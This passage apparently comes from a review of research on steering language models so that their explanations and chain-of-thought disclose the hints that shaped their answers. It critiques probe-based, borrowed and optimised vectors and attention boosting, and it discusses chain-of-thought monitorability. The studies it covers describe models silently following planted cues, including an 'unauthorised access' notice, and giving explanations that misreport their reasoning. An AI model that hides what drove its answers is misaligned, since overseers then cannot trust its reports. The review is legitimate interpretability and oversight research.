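where P is the probability that the model assigns to each token with v added to its activations. The search starts from a vector of length 1. At each step, the researchers calculate how L would change with each entry of v and adjust v to reduce L, leaving the model's weights alone. They take at most 20 steps, with a step size of 0.05, and don't let v grow longer than 5.

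In the cue-specific version, the target passages mention the particular cue in the prompt. The generic version uses one fixed passage for all cues, which expresses an intention to consider the hints in the problem without naming a cue. The prompts used in the search still contain a cue, however, and expressing an intention to consider a hint differs from reporting its influence.

Optimisation finds a vector that changes the output, at least for the target text, whereas a difference of means may capture something that has no effect on what the model writes. Optimisation also needs no examples of faithful reasoning. This is convenient, but it means that any vector that makes the target text likely satisfies the objective, including one that only triggers the opening words.

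### Probe weights and borrowed vectors

Ley and colleagues worked on the separate attention heads of Llama-3-8B instead of the residual stream. For each head, they trained a logistic-regression probe to predict whether the model's chain of thought would score above the median on early answering, using four-fifths of the questions for training and the rest for checking. The probe multiplies each entry of the head's activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. The list of weights, θ, is a direction in the head's activation space, and they used it as the steering vector.

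They picked the 2, 4 or 8 best heads and added

α · θ · σ

to the output of each, where σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along θ. Scaling by σ makes the size of the push comparable across heads. (The gains in faithfulness were slight.)

Probe weights and differences of means can point in different directions on the same data. In the two-dimensional example, the difference of means is (2, 1). A logistic-regression probe trained to separate the four points as sharply as possible will approach the direction (1, 1), because that leaves the widest gap between the groups. The difference of means shows how the average faithful example differs from the average unfaithful one, while the probe's weights give the direction that separates the two groups most reliably. When the vectors have thousands of entries, or the groups overlap, the two directions can differ much more.

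Ley and colleagues describe the probe's input as the activations for the question. Early-answering scores are low on questions the model can answer before reasoning, so the probe could succeed by detecting questions that the model has to work out. Adding θ would then push the model towards treating a question as difficult, whether or not its reasoning became more faithful.

Using a vector derived for a related behavior requires no faithfulness labels. Bhan and colleagues took a hallucination vector from Rimsky and colleagues (2024) and a deceptiveness vector from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), and subtracted each from the model's activations during generation. The idea is that a model that misreports its reasons is doing something like making up facts or deceiving someone, so suppressing either behavior might make its explanations more faithful. Rimsky and colleagues used Llama 2,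 and a vector from one model isn't meaningful in another model's activation space, so Bhan and colleagues presumably recomputed the vectors for the Gemma models they steered.

### Choosing the layer

To choose which layer to steer, Nguyen and colleagues train a probe at every layer to predict whether the response mentions the cue. They steer at the layer whose probe has the highest AUROC on held-out questions. AUROC is the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen response that mentions the cue than to one that doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.0.

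Every probe scored 1.00 on the training questions. This score is uninformative about the model, because an activation has 2,560 to 4,096 entries and the probes had only about 260 to 1,100 training examples. With more entries than examples, a linear classifier can nearly always fit even random labels. The table gives the results on held-out questions for the best layer in each setting.

| Dataset | Range across models and cues | Average, Gemma-3 4B | Average, Qwen-3.5 9B | Average, Gemma-3 12B |
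|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.71–0.98 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| BBH | 0.62–0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| GPQA | 0.61–0.70 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.64 |

When the researchers pooled cues or datasets, the scores fell to between about 0.57 and 0.60. The probes plainly detect something on MMLU, but on GPQA there may be little to detect. The researchers chose the best layer using the same questions they scored it on, which they acknowledge makes the figures optimistic. A GPQA setting has about 137 test questions, so by a rough calculation, a useless probe's AUROC would vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.05. The best of thirty such probes would reach about 0.60 if they were independent. Probes on neighbouring layers are not independent, so the best would score somewhat lower, but several of the GPQA scores are not far above that level.

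If the scores are mostly noise, the choice of layer is mostly arbitrary. For the four cues on GPQA, the procedure picked layers 3, 32, 33 and 15 of Gemma-3 4B, and layers 15, 12, 7 and 41 of the 12B model. It seems unlikely that mentioning a professor and mentioning metadata depend on opposite ends of the same network. As Nguyen and colleagues point out, the scatter also makes results harder to compare, because a difference between two cues or datasets could be due to the layers used. All four kinds of vector use the layer chosen by a probe on the model's own responses, and that layer may not suit an optimised vector.

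Bhan and colleagues instead steer every layer where the probe's F1 score exceeds 60%. F1 combines precision (the share of explanations labeled faithful that are faithful) with recall (the share of faithful explanations that the probe finds). When the probes beyond layer 5 vote together, they score between 61.1% and 74.5%, depending on the model and the task. Bhan and colleagues take this as evidence that faithfulness has a linear structure.

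Whether these scores are good depends on which kind of F1 they are. On the two-step questions, 53 to 65% of the Gemma models' explanations are faithful, so labelling every explanation faithful would give an ordinary F1 of 69 to 78%. If the researchers averaged F1 over both labels, guessing would score around 50% on balanced data, so the probes have learned something, though not much. Occhipinti and colleagues claim more cautiously that the middle-to-late layers of reasoning models encode faithfulness linearly "to some extent".

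### Do the vectors agree with one another?

If faithfulness were a single direction in activation space, vectors built from different tasks should point roughly the same way. Cosine similarity measures this:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors with the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Bhan and colleagues compared their vectors in Gemma-2 27B with one another and with the borrowed ones. Each figure is the strongest similarity at any layer that passed their F1 threshold.

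| | Ledgar | Two-step questions | Hallucination | Deceptiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 0.49 | 0.28 | −0.32 | −0.19 |
| Ledgar | | −0.37 | −0.38 | 0.21 |
| Two-step questions | | | −0.28 | −0.20 |
| Hallucination | | | | 0.34 |

Most of the signs are as expected. The faithfulness vectors for news, contracts and two-step questions all point away from hallucination, and those for news and contracts are fairly similar. But the vector for contracts points away from the one for two-step questions (−0.37) and towards deceptiveness (0.21). Taken at face value, the −0.37 means that steering for faithfulness on two-step questions would push explanations of contract clauses towards unfaithfulness at that layer.

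The possible sign error in the classification scores can't easily explain this. It would have reversed the AG News vector as well as the Ledgar one, yet the AG News vector is positively correlated with the vector for the two-step questions. Bhan and colleagues describe the vectors for different tasks as positively correlated overall, but there are only three pairs and one is clearly negative.

A second test, which used vectors from one task to detect faithfulness on another, gives a matching pattern. In Gemma-2 27B, the two-step vector detected faithfulness on AG News with an F1 of 61.3%, and the AG News vector did so on Ledgar with 63.1%, but the two-step vector scored only 36.1% on Ledgar. No vector transferred well in the two smaller Gemma models, where scores ranged from 40.0% to 56.1%. These results look more like several task-specific faithfulness directions that partly overlap in the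 largest model than like a single direction.

Every figure in the table is statistically significant at the 1% level, but that level is easy to reach. In the models that Nguyen and colleagues studied, the cosine of two random directions has a standard deviation of only 0.016 to 0.020, so even a cosine of 0.06 would be significant. Real activations are also far from random, so two vectors could have a cosine of 0.3 just because both partly measure the length of the text. Taking the strongest value across layers inflates the figures further.

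Nguyen and colleagues compared methods of constructing the vector on GPQA questions with the professor cue. In Gemma-3 12B, the contrastive vector (from averaging judged responses) and the synthetic vector (from averaging templates) pointed in similar directions, with a cosine of 0.80. The cosine was 0.26 in Gemma-3 4B and −0.01 in Qwen-3.5 9B. Only the 12B model responded reliably to steering, so agreement between methods may indicate that a real direction exists.

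The optimised vectors, however, were nearly at right angles to both of the others in all three models, with cosines between -0.04 and 0.04. The specific and generic versions were only moderately similar to each other, with cosines of 0.23 to 0.43. Yet all four methods changed cue acknowledgement by similar amounts. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that similar behaviour doesn't require a shared direction. This is plausible, since later layers can turn many different changes into the same words. But they measured these angles on GPQA, where the professor cue showed no clear effect even in the 12B model, rather than on MMLU, where it showed a clear effect.

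Vectors for different cues also agree in some cases and not in others. In Gemma-3 12B, the contrastive vectors for the professor, metadata and unauthorised-access cues had cosines of 0.49 to 0.82 with one another, while the grading-code vector pointed slightly away from all three. In the 4B model, the grading-code and unauthorised-access vectors were almost opposite, with a cosine of −0.84. The synthetic vectors agreed much better when the researchers compared them at one middle layer, with average cosines of 0.88, 0.71 and 0.88 in the three models. Shared wording in the templates could explain some of that agreement.

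### Why a property that probes can detect may not be steerable

A successful probe shows that activations carry information about a property. Steering works only if later layers also use that information to generate text.

The model might store the information without using it in this way. After a model writes about the professor, its activations contain a record of having done so, because it reads its own text, and a probe can easily detect that record. Adding the record at the start of a new response would not necessarily make the model mention a professor, and might even signal that it already has. Vectors read from finished explanations, or averaged over whole responses, can have this problem. A probe can also succeed by detecting something that merely accompanies faithfulness, such as an easy question or a short explanation, and steering would then change that instead.

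Across the four cues on GPQA, Nguyen and colleagues found no relationship between how well a probe detected acknowledgement and how much steering changed it. In Gemma-3 12B, the grading-code cue had the highest probe score (0.66) and the smallest steering effect. But that model's probe scores range only from 0.61 to 0.66, a spread smaller than the uncertainty in any one score, so this test could hardly have detected a relationship even if there was one.

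In Bas and Novak's larger sample of 50 behaviours, the separation between positive and negative examples was almost uncorrelated with how strongly steering produced the behaviour (r = −0.045, p = 0.756). They describe the separation in one place as a difference in activations and in another as a difference in how strongly the example texts show the trait, so they may not have tested what a probe would detect. They also cite Tan and colleagues (2024), who found that many behaviours didn't respond to steering at any layer or strength, and that some vectors produced the opposite of the intended behaviour.

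A property can be both detectable and steerable. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, trained probes to predict a model's final answer before it had written any reasoning. The probes achieved an AUROC above 0.9 on most tasks, and steering along the same directions flipped more than half of the answers. Vectors orthogonal to the probe's direction flipped far fewer. Any large enough change to the activations will alter some answers, so this comparison is needed to distinguish a direction the model uses from one that merely disturbs it. Nguyen and colleagues report no control with random or orthogonal vectors, so part of their vectors' effect could come from disturbing the model in general.

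## Steering explanations written after the answer

Once a model has written its answer, steering can change only the explanation. Bhan and colleagues add the same vector to the residual stream for every question. Alon, Zimerman and Wolf (2026), in *Faithfulness Serum*, instead direct the model's attention to the prompt words that seem to have produced the answer. Both groups report gains in faithfulness, though in most of their tests the majority of unfaithful explanations stayed unfaithful.

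### One vector for every question

Bhan and colleagues steered the 2B, 9B and 27B versions of Gemma-2 on their two-step questions, such as those asking for the country of a film's director. They added their own faithfulness vector at a strength of 1, at every layer where the probe's F1 score exceeded 60%. In separate runs, they subtracted the borrowed hallucination and deceptiveness vectors, at a strength of −1. They counted how many unfaithful explanations became faithful, meaning the link named in the explanation now matched one that the decoder had found in the model's activations.

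| Model | Faithfulness vector added | Hallucination vector subtracted | Deceptiveness vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 11.1% | 10.0% | 4.2% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 8.7% | 8.5% | 4.5% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 11.0% | 9.2% | 3.9% |

Even the best vector left about nine in ten unfaithful explanations unfaithful, and the largest model responded no better than the smallest.

The labels on the paper's first two results may be swapped. The overall figures can be recomputed from the appendix, which breaks each result down by type of explanation and lists how common each type is. The appendix table captioned as hallucination suppression exactly reproduces the faithfulness column, and the one captioned as faithfulness exactly reproduces the hallucination column. The two columns differ by less than two percentage points, so the size of the effect is similar either way. But the paper claims that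 its purpose-built vector slightly outperforms the borrowed hallucination vector, and if the appendix captions are correct, the reverse is true.

### What a converted explanation looks like

Before steering, one of the converted explanations named Morris Halle as Carol Chomsky's husband. With the faithfulness vector added, the model named Noam Chomsky as her husband and William Chomsky, its original answer, as her father-in-law. The activations decoded to a description of Noam Chomsky as a renowned American linguist, so the new explanation counts as faithful, and it is also true.

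A less famous surname would make the example more convincing. The decoder reads the activations at the last token of "Carol Chomsky", and a model asked to describe "Chomsky" may well describe Noam Chomsky even if it didn't use information about him to work out the answer.

The appendix sorts the unfaithful explanations by whether they named the right link and whether the decoder found that link. The ranges below cover all three models and right and wrong answers.

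| Explanation before steering | Made faithful by the faithfulness or hallucination vector | Made faithful by the deceptiveness vector |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong link or none, though the decoder found the right one | 13–58% | 3–19% |
| Wrong link or none, and the decoder didn't find the right one | 7–16% | 3–8% |
| Right link, but the decoder didn't find it | 1–6% | 1–6% |

Both of the stronger vectors do best in the first row, where the right link is available for the model to report, as a useful vector should. But these explanations make up only 3 to 6% of the total. The deceptiveness vector shows the same pattern more weakly, so a general disturbance could explain part of it. A model that abandons a wrong link will often report the right one instead, which is scored as faithful only if the decoder has found that link.

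The second row accounts for roughly half to three-fifths of all conversions. According to the appendix, these explanations usually replaced one wrong link with another wrong link that the decoder had found. If the decoder is right about what the model was doing, this is a real gain, because a developer can use the new explanation to see where the reasoning went wrong. The match could also be luck, because the link only has to appear in one of fourteen decoded descriptions.

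In the third row, the explanations that became faithful named the right link both before and after steering. The score must therefore have changed for some other reason, such as a different spelling of the name or a different set of decoded descriptions. If the researchers decoded the activations again with steering on, the vector may have changed the evidence rather than the explanation.

### Regressions and missing controls

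Steering can also make a faithful explanation unfaithful. If U is the share of explanations that are unfaithful without steering, F the share that are faithful, c the conversion rate and r the regression rate, then

net change in faithfulness = c · U − r · F

The appendix has diagrams showing some explanations becoming faithful under steering and others becoming unfaithful, but neither the text nor the tables say how often faithful explanations become unfaithful. The rate that would cancel the gains can be calculated from the paper's figures. Weighted by how often the 27B model answers correctly, about 62.1% of its explanations are faithful without steering and 37.9% are not. Making 11.0% of the unfaithful ones faithful adds 4.2 percentage points. If 6.7% of the faithful explanations became unfaithful, that would cancel this gain.

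The corresponding figures are 3.8 points and 6.8% for the 9B model, and 4.8 points and 8.4% for the 2B model. Overall faithfulness therefore rose by at most four or five points, and it may have risen much less or fallen. Regressions are quite likely, because steering strong enough to make the model replace the name Morris Halle could also make it replace a correct name.

Bhan and colleagues don't report a control using a random vector of the same length. The nearest substitute is the deceptiveness vector, which converted about 4% of unfaithful explanations. If that 4% came from disturbing the model in general, the faithfulness vector itself would account for 4 to 7 percentage points of its conversion rate. This comparison is rough because the paper doesn't report whether the vectors had similar lengths, and a longer vector disturbs the model more at the same steering strength.

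The experiment also uses NeuroFaith's faithfulness score to label the examples that go into the vector, to help choose the layers, and to evaluate the result. If the score wrongly rewarded explanations that name the most famous person associated with a surname, the vector would push the model towards famous names, and this would count as greater faithfulness. The paper doesn't mention setting aside separate questions for testing the vector, but new questions scored the same way wouldn't fix this problem.

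A different test of faithfulness would help more. Bhan and colleagues had already checked, for unsteered explanations, whether telling the model the correct link helped most when its explanation suggested it should. Repeating this check with the steered explanations would show whether they were any more useful for locating the model's mistakes, but Bhan and colleagues don't report doing so.

The paper's steering results all come from the two-step questions. For the two text-classification datasets, AG News and Ledgar, it reports only that probes can detect faithfulness. The abstract of the ICML 2026 version by Bhan and colleagues mentions improving faithfulness through steering but doesn't say on which task. The two-step results don't show that the method would work for classification, especially since in the 27B model the vector for two-step questions pointed partly away from the one for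 Ledgar's contract clauses.

### Directing attention to what produced the answer

After the model answers, Alon and colleagues calculate how much each token of the question contributed to that answer. They then increase the model's attention to the important tokens while it explains the answer. This method doesn't need examples of faithful explanations.

They calculate the contributions with PE-LRP, a form of layer-wise relevance propagation. The method starts from the score the model gave the first token of its answer and works backwards through the network, dividing the score at each layer among that layer's inputs according to how much each contributed. This gives each question token i a relevance score Rᵢ between 0 and 1. PE stands for positional encoding, the information about each token's place in the text, which older versions of the method didn't trace properly. The calculation takes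 one extra backward pass through the model.

An attention head gives every earlier token a weight, and these weights add up to 1. While the model writes its explanation, Alon and colleagues change the weight on each question token from Aᵢ to

A′ᵢ = Aᵢ + α · Rᵢ

For example, a head might give the word "professor" a weight of 0.01. If the word's relevance is 0.9 and α is 0.06, the weight rises to 0.064, more than six times its original value. A word with the same starting weight but a relevance of 0.05 would rise only to 0.013. The model's own words and the system prompt get no boost.

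This is closer to ordinary activation steering than it looks. A head's output is the sum of Aᵢuᵢ over all the earlier tokens, where uᵢ is the information it takes from token i. Adding αRᵢ to the weights therefore adds

α · Σᵢ Rᵢuᵢ

to the output. The model has already processed the question, so neither Rᵢ nor uᵢ changes as the explanation gets longer. Each head receives the same added vector at every token of the explanation. The difference from Bhan and colleagues' method is that this vector is new for each question and carries information from the words that mattered in that question.

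Alon and colleagues intervene at layers 17, 18 and 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. To choose them, they converted each layer's activations into a score for the model's chosen option. Across 100 questions, the score stayed near zero until about layer 17 and then rose sharply, which they interpret as the point where the answer becomes fixed. In a later test, also with 100 questions, intervening at these layers worked better than intervening at other groups of three for every kind of cue.

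The researchers set the steering strength α to the highest value that kept the text readable. They measured readability with distinct-1, the number of different words in a text divided by its total number of words, and treated any text scoring below 40% as repetitive. Repetitive explanations became much more common at an α of 0.06 for Llama 3.1 8B and above 0.1 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so the researchers used 0.06 and 0.1.

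Distinct-1 detects loops but not nonsense. One of the paper's examples, about the energy of a photon, scores 40.5% and passes, even though it confuses two kinds of atom and repeats itself. Another explanation, about power in consulting relationships, is readable but scores 39.4% and fails because it is long, and longer texts reuse more words.

### How often the explanations mention the cue

Alon and colleagues use the same four kinds of cue as Nguyen and colleagues. Like Zaman and Srivastava, they count only the questions where the cue makes the model switch to the cued option. But they have the model answer first, then ask it for an explanation and check whether the explanation mentions the cue. They collected 1,000 switches on MMLU for each cue. With Llama, this took 1,182 questions for the professor cue and 3,378 for the grading code.

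Alon and colleagues asked for explanations with two main prompts. In the general prompt, they asked for the reasons behind the choice. In the specific prompt, they told the model to list information from the question and then, separately, any hint external to the question. They treat the specific prompt as an approximate upper limit on what prompting can achieve, since it nearly tells the model that there was a hint. The table gives the percentage of explanations that another model, Qwen2.5-14B, judged to rely on the cue, before and after the attention change. This judge agreed with three human reviewers about 93% of the time on 96 explanations.

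| Cue | Llama, general prompt | Llama, specific prompt | Qwen, general prompt | Qwen, specific prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access | 8.6 → 15.9 | 48.3 → 62.3 | 14.1 → 29.6 | 12.5 → 30.3 |
| Metadata | 3.0 → 10.0 | 7.2 → 13.4 | 11.6 → 22.3 | 13.4 → 20.6 |
| Professor | 36.1 → 47.7 | 59.4 → 65.6 | 66.3 → 69.1 | 82.9 → 83.2 |
| Grading code | 2.8 → 10.7 | 24.5 → 25.8 | 14.4 → 17.3 | 9.8 → 17.1 |

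All sixteen comparisons show an improvement. Unlike NeuroFaith's conversion rates, these figures subtract any explanations that stopped mentioning the cue. A few of the gains are too small to mean much. With the grading code and the general prompt, Qwen's score rose by 2.9 points according to the judge but fell by 1.3 points when the researchers searched the explanations for keywords.

For Llama, using a more specific prompt often increased acknowledgement of cues more than steering did. Switching from the general to the specific prompt raised acknowledgement of the unauthorised-access cue from 8.6% to 48.3%, while steering with the general prompt raised it only to 15.9%. The specific prompt also did more than steering for the professor and grading-code cues. For Qwen, steering did more for every cue except the professor. Combining the specific prompt with steering gave the highest score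 for every cue in Llama and for two of the four in Qwen, so steering adds something that the specific prompt doesn't provide.

The improvement can come with strange text. In one example, the model chose "700 to 899" as the estimate for 153 + 44 because a notice about unauthorised access had contained that answer. Its original explanation calculated 197 and then placed 197 between 700 and 899. The steered explanation described the answer as obtained "through the system", calculated 197 again, and gave "100 to 299" as a better choice. This is far more useful to a reader, although the recorded answer is still wrong.

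Alon and colleagues ran a partial control that the NeuroFaith experiment lacks. They replaced the PE-LRP scores with scores from attention rollout, a simpler method that estimates each token's importance from the attention weights alone. On 100 questions for each cue, Llama mentioned the professor in 34% of explanations without steering, 45% with attention rollout and 49% with PE-LRP. So most of the gain for the professor came from attending to the question, whichever of the two methods supplied the scores. For the other three cues, PE-LRP raised the rate by 7, 12 and 8 points, and attention rollout by only 1, 3 and 3. These figures are imprecise because each cue had only 100 questions, but they suggest that the choice of relevance scores matters.

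Steering only the first token or first sentence of the explanation had little effect on Llama with the general prompt. The gains appeared when the researchers steered the whole explanation.

The cue changed the answer in every test question, so a method that made the model attribute its answer to a cue every time would get a perfect score. The relevance scores should prevent this, because a cue that had no influence should get little relevance. But Alon and colleagues report no test on questions where a cue was present but did not change the answer. The same problem affects the specific prompt, which could lead a model to report a hint because the user asked for one.

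The gains extend beyond multiple-choice MMLU questions. With the general prompt, Llama's acknowledgement of the metadata cue rose from 3.0% to 35.0% on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions. It rose from 5.9% to 34.1% when Llama had to answer MMLU questions in its own words. With the specific prompt, however, steering sometimes reduced acknowledgement. Acknowledgement of the professor fell from 82.0% to 74.6% on CommonsenseQA and from 77.7% to 67.7% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. Alon and colleagues suggest that such drops may have occurred because they had tuned α for the general prompt.

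Acknowledgement also depends on who gives the hint. With a shorter version of the cue, Llama credited a Stanford professor in 21.2% of its explanations and a taxi driver in 2.3%. Steering raised these to 43.8% and 13.0%, which widened the gap. Small changes in the cue's wording can affect acknowledgement as much as steering does. Before steering, Llama credited the professor in 36.1% of its explanations with the longer cue, 14.9 points more than with the shorter one. That difference is larger than any of Llama's gains with the general prompt in the table above.

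Adjusting α for each explanation works better still. This version of the method generates an explanation, raises α by 0.01 if distinct-1 is above 45% or lowers it by 0.005 if distinct-1 is below 35%, and tries again up to 15 times. With the general prompt, this raised Llama's acknowledgement of the grading code from 10.7% at a fixed α to 34.0%, and of the professor from 47.7% to 62.3%. It needs about seven attempts per explanation. It also keeps increasing α until the text is nearly as repetitive as the level the researchers had treated as a warning sign, and they report no human ratings of readability.

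### Moving a report without tying it to its cause

Work on stated confidence shows why it matters whether a vector carries information about the particular question. A model that says it is 90% sure of an answer is reporting on itself, and this report is easy to check because it is a number. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar compared models' stated chances of being right with the chances indicated by their activations.

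They had three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters answer each question 50 times to find out how often they were right. They then trained one linear probe to predict this accuracy from the activations just before the model answered, and another to predict the confidence the model stated when asked only for a rating. In Qwen2.5-7B, the accuracy probe explained up to 55% of the variation on new questions, and the confidence probe up to 85%. But the two probes' directions were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 at every layer. Removing the ten directions that best predicted accuracy left the confidence probe with at least 96% of its predictive power.

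Let u be the accuracy direction and v the direction for stated confidence. Steering along v changes the model's internal estimate of its accuracy to

(h + αv) · u = h · u + α(v · u) ≈ h · u

because v · u is close to zero. The model's statement can change while its internal estimate stays where it was. On MATH, a set of competition problems, steering moved the average confidence stated by Mistral 7B from 65% down to 23% or up to 99%. In these runs the model was only rating itself and not solving the problems, so its ability was the same throughout.

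A constant push like this can correct a model that is overconfident on average, but it can't make the model more confident on the questions it will get right and less confident on the ones it will get wrong. To do that, Miao and Ungar use the accuracy probe to set a target confidence for each question, then choose the steering strength that makes the model state roughly that confidence. On MATH, expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, fell from 14.9 to 3.7 for Llama, from 35.1 to 3.3 for Mistral and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen.

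The accuracy of these numbers comes from the probe, which produces an estimate for each question, rather than from steering, which makes the model output that estimate. Someone who only wanted a reliable confidence figure could display the probe's estimate directly. The paper doesn't report how well calibrated the probe is by itself, so it is unclear whether steering adds anything beyond including the number in the model's response.

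The comparison is limited because an explanation has much more content than a number, but NeuroFaith's vector resembles the constant push. It is the same whether the missing link is Noam Chomsky or Ingmar Bergman, so it can't specify which name the model should give. It can only make the model more likely to use information it already has, and the low conversion rates suggest that this seldom happens. Faithfulness Serum is more like the two-stage method because it first identifies what influenced the particular answer and then pushes the explanation towards it. Its explanations can only be as faithful as the relevance scores, but they are at least tied to the question.

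Whether the confidence and accuracy directions are at right angles also depends on the task. When Miao and Ungar computed the directions from differences of means instead of probe weights, the cosine between them was as high as +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, and as low as −0.63 when it also had to solve the problem in the same response. In the combined task, larger changes to the stated confidence reduced accuracy more, though they give no figures for the loss. They avoid the problem by steering the confidence rating in a separate run, which isn't possible when the steered text is the reasoning that leads to the answer.

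## Steering reasoning to disclose the hints that shaped an answer

When a model reasons before it answers, researchers can use steering to try to get the reasoning to mention a hint that the model would otherwise have followed silently. Two groups reported such experiments in 2026. Occhipinti, Abate and Schoots report a recovery rate of up to 46%, and Nguyen and colleagues report gains of 0 to 26 percentage points, depending on the model and the questions. These figures can't be compared directly because the two groups count different things.

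### A recovery rate of up to 46%

In *Probing and Steering Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness in Language Models*, Occhipinti and colleagues steer "thinking" models, which are trained to write out long reasoning before answering. The abstract reports "monitorability recovery rates up to 46% with collateral effects below 5%". This seems to mean that up to 46% of the unfaithful chains of thought became faithful after steering, but the abstract defines neither figure and names no models or datasets. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) describe the work as steering "hint-induced unfaithful spans", which suggests that in the unfaithful cases, the model used a hint without disclosing it.

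"Up to" means that 46% is the best result, and the typical one could be much lower. "Collateral effects" might mean wrong answers, garbled text, or faithful reasoning that became unfaithful. If the 5% limit covers that last kind, 46% is impressive. If it covers only lost accuracy, steering could have made many responses stop mentioning the hint.

*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) treats monitorability as separate from faithfulness. It calls a behaviour monitorable if a monitor can detect it from the reasoning or the response more accurately than a baseline can. In one of its studies, a monitor had to tell whether a hint from an authority had changed a model's answer. The monitor got a small, balanced set of cases right, but so did a rule that looked only at the final answer, so this result doesn't show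 that the reasoning helped. If Occhipinti and colleagues use "monitorability" in a similar sense, their 46% measures how often an observer can spot the use of the hint, and the rest of the reasoning might still be inaccurate.

### How much more often the models mentioned the cue

Nguyen and colleagues steered Gemma-3 4B, Qwen-3.5 9B and Gemma-3 12B, using all four of their misleading cues on GPQA but only the professor cue on MMLU and BBH. They dropped questions where the unsteered response was incoherent or stuck in a loop, built each vector from about two-thirds of the rest, and tested it on the remaining third. That left about 137 test questions for each cue on GPQA, 160 on MMLU and 163 on BBH.

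The model answered each test question with and without steering, and always picked its most probable next token. If C is the share of all responses that mention the cue only with steering, and R the share that mention it only without steering, then

change in acknowledgement = C − R

The table gives this change on GPQA in percentage points, with C and R in brackets. The vectors are contrastive, with α = 5, and each was built from the cue it was tested on. Some differences are off by a point because of rounding.

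| Cue | Gemma-3 4B | Qwen-3.5 9B | Gemma-3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor | +2 (13, 11) | +5 (15, 10) | +6 (22, 16) |
| Metadata | −7 (7, 13) | −2 (6, 9) | +4 (19, 15) |
| Grading code | +2 (12, 10) | +6 (16, 9) | +1 (15, 15) |
| Unauthorised access | −1 (6, 8) | −4 (11, 15) | +18 (28, 9) |

In the two smaller models, the gains and losses roughly canceled out. In the 12B model, acknowledgement rose from 47% to 54% across the four cues.

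The sampling error of such a change is

standard error = √((C + R − (C − R)²) / n)

where n is the number of questions. For the pooled result this gives a 90% interval of roughly 3 to 11 points, so the gain is probably real. But most of it comes from the unauthorised-access cue. The other three average about 4 points, with an interval that includes zero. That cue also told the model that it could decide for itself whether to use the information, which practically invites a comment. And Nguyen and colleagues steered it at layer 41, compared with layers 7 to 15 for the others, so the layer may have mattered as much as the cue.

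The clearest effect was on MMLU. With the professor cue, the 12B model's acknowledgement rate rose from 62% to 89%, which Nguyen and colleagues report as a gain of 26 points (90% interval ±7 points). On BBH, the gain was 10 ± 5 points. With the same cue on GPQA, the gain was 6 ± 9 points, which is indistinguishable from no effect.

The smaller models did no better when the researchers pooled the three datasets. A vector built from all three changed acknowledgement of the professor by 0 points in the 4B model and 2 in the 9B. Qwen showed a gain of 4 points on GPQA at α = 7.5, the only result in either smaller model whose interval excluded zero. The researchers call this gain marginal, and it may be due to chance. They tried three strengths and four kinds of vector on each model, which gives 24 separate 90% intervals, and about two of those would be expected to exclude zero by chance.

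A single judge, GPT-5 nano, produced all these labels, and Nguyen and colleagues did not check them against human labels or a second judge. Rates of acknowledgement can vary a lot between studies. In *Lie to Me*, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 74.8% of the time, although Chen and colleagues had earlier found 39%. *Lie to Me* suggests that its hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that its judge defined acknowledgement more broadly.

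A change under steering is more robust than an absolute rate, because the same judge scores both sets of responses. Suppose it recognises a share s of the real acknowledgements and wrongly credits a share f of the silent responses. Then

measured rate = f + (s − f) · true rate

measured change = (s − f) · true change

If s is 90% and f is 10%, a true gain of 30 points appears as 24. Constant error rates therefore shrink the measured effect. The judge's errors can exaggerate it only if steering changes how often they occur, which could happen here. Under the judge's instructions, a reference to "percentage statistics" counts as acknowledging the metadata cue, but a chemistry answer might mention percentages for other reasons. The judge must also count mentions in degenerate text, such as a response that repeats the word "professor" in a loop, and steering made degenerate text slightly more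 common.

### Why the two headline figures can't be compared

A recovery rate counts only the responses that were silent before steering. The headline figures from Nguyen and colleagues count every response and subtract the regressions. If a is the share of responses that mention the cue without steering, then

recovery rate = C / (1 − a)

Nguyen and colleagues also built one vector from all four GPQA cues together. Without steering, the 12B model mentioned the cue in 47% of responses (a). Steering added a mention to 20% of all responses (C) and removed one from 12% (R), for a net gain of only 8 points. The vector therefore recovered 38% of the responses that had not mentioned the cue (20 of every 53), which is not far from 46%, but it also removed the mention from 12 of every 47 responses that had included one.

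These recovery rates are arithmetic from the published figures, and Nguyen and colleagues don't report them. The table repeats the calculation for other settings.

| Setting | Silent without steering | Silent responses recovered | Acknowledging responses lost | Net gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 4B, GPQA, one vector for all cues | 48% | 19% | 21% | −2 |
| Qwen-3.5 9B, GPQA, one vector for all cues | 53% | 21% | 28% | −2 |
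| Gemma-3 12B, GPQA, one vector for all cues | 53% | 38% | 26% | +8 |
| Gemma-3 12B, GPQA, professor | 45% | 49% | 29% | +6 |
| Gemma-3 12B, MMLU, professor | 38% | 76% | 5% | +26 |

The 4B model has a recovery rate of 19% even though acknowledgement fell overall. One would expect this from a vector that disturbs the text without pushing it in any particular direction. A small disturbance can change one word early in the reasoning, which may change everything after it. Where a model was nearly as likely to mention the professor as not, the new version may do the opposite of the original. Conversions and regressions then cancel out, but the recovery rate counts only the conversions.

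By the same convention, Nguyen and colleagues could have reported recovery of "up to 76%". Their GPQA result with the professor cue would also have exceeded 46%, even though its net gain can't be distinguished from zero. So the 46% from Occhipinti and colleagues could reflect a strong effect, as on MMLU, or a weak one, as on GPQA. If their collateral effects include regressions, the 46% is closer to the MMLU result.

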